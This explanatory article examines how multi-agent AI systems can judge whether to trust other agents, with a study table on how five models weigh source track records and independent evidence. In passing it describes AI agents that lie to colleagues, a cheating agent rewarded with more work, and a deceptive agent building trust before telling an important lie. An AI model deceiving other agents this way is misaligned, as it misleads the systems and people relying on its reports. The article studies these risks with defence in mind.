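More suspicion should help an agent with the lying scout but hurt it in the hidden-profile test, where it has to believe a colleague who contradicts the apparent consensus. Suppose half of the lone claims an agent hears are lies and half are decisive facts, and that it accepts a share t of them without considering who made them. It judges correctly when it accepts a fact or rejects a lie, so its accuracy is

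0.5 × t + 0.5 × (1 − t) = 50%.

Changing t only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. If the agent could tell liars from honest colleagues 90% of the time, it would judge 90% of these claims correctly.

Source records can help an agent tell the two situations apart if they show who was in a position to observe each fact. The other scouts could see part of what the liar described, so their disagreement was evidence against it. In the hidden-profile test, nobody else had seen the private fact, so the others' silence was not evidence that it was false.

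Making agents better listeners would solve only part of the hidden-profile problem. In human groups, people often fail to mention a fact that only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree. If agents do the same, a group may also need a rule that each agent reports its private evidence before any agent proposes an answer.

### What source-specific trust requires

Anthropic points out that people don't trust everyone equally. Courts give less weight to testimony from witnesses with an interest in the outcome, but still protect a lone witness. A person caught lying loses a reputation that took time to build. Agents usually don't have a reputation to lose, or colleagues who remember them.

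To build reputations, a system needs stable identities and a persistent record for each agent. Without stable identities, a liar can impersonate a trusted agent or start again under a new name. Cao and Dou describe Epistemic Context Learning, a method that uses earlier interactions to build a reliability profile for each agent.

The system must also find out which of a source's past claims were true, and it needs many claims to judge the source reliably. A source that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten claims right, so after ten claims it could pass for one that is right 90% of the time. If the check is flawed, the system can reward the wrong agents, as when coordinators in Hu and colleagues' experiments gave more work to a cheater. A deceptive agent could also tell the truth until others trusted it enough to believe an important lie.

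Finally, source records only help if agents use them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often. They then swapped the two track records and measured how often the models' choices changed. The table shows the results for five of the models, and how much their choices depended on whether the reports came from independent evidence.

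| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

All five models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this information when choosing, while GPT-6 Sol always followed the more reliable source. GPT-6 Sol's choices hardly depended on whether the evidence was independent, so several agents repeating one reliable source might still mislead it. A designer would need to test whether each model uses information about reliability and independence before relying on either.

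Instructions can change how models weigh sources. When Zhang and colleagues gave two other Qwen models a structured list of the evidence, adding a rule for weighing it increased the effect of track records by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. Such a rule may be unnecessary when an agent can look up the answer. Once a trusted record settled the question, all five models in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time, regardless of how they had weighed the sources before.
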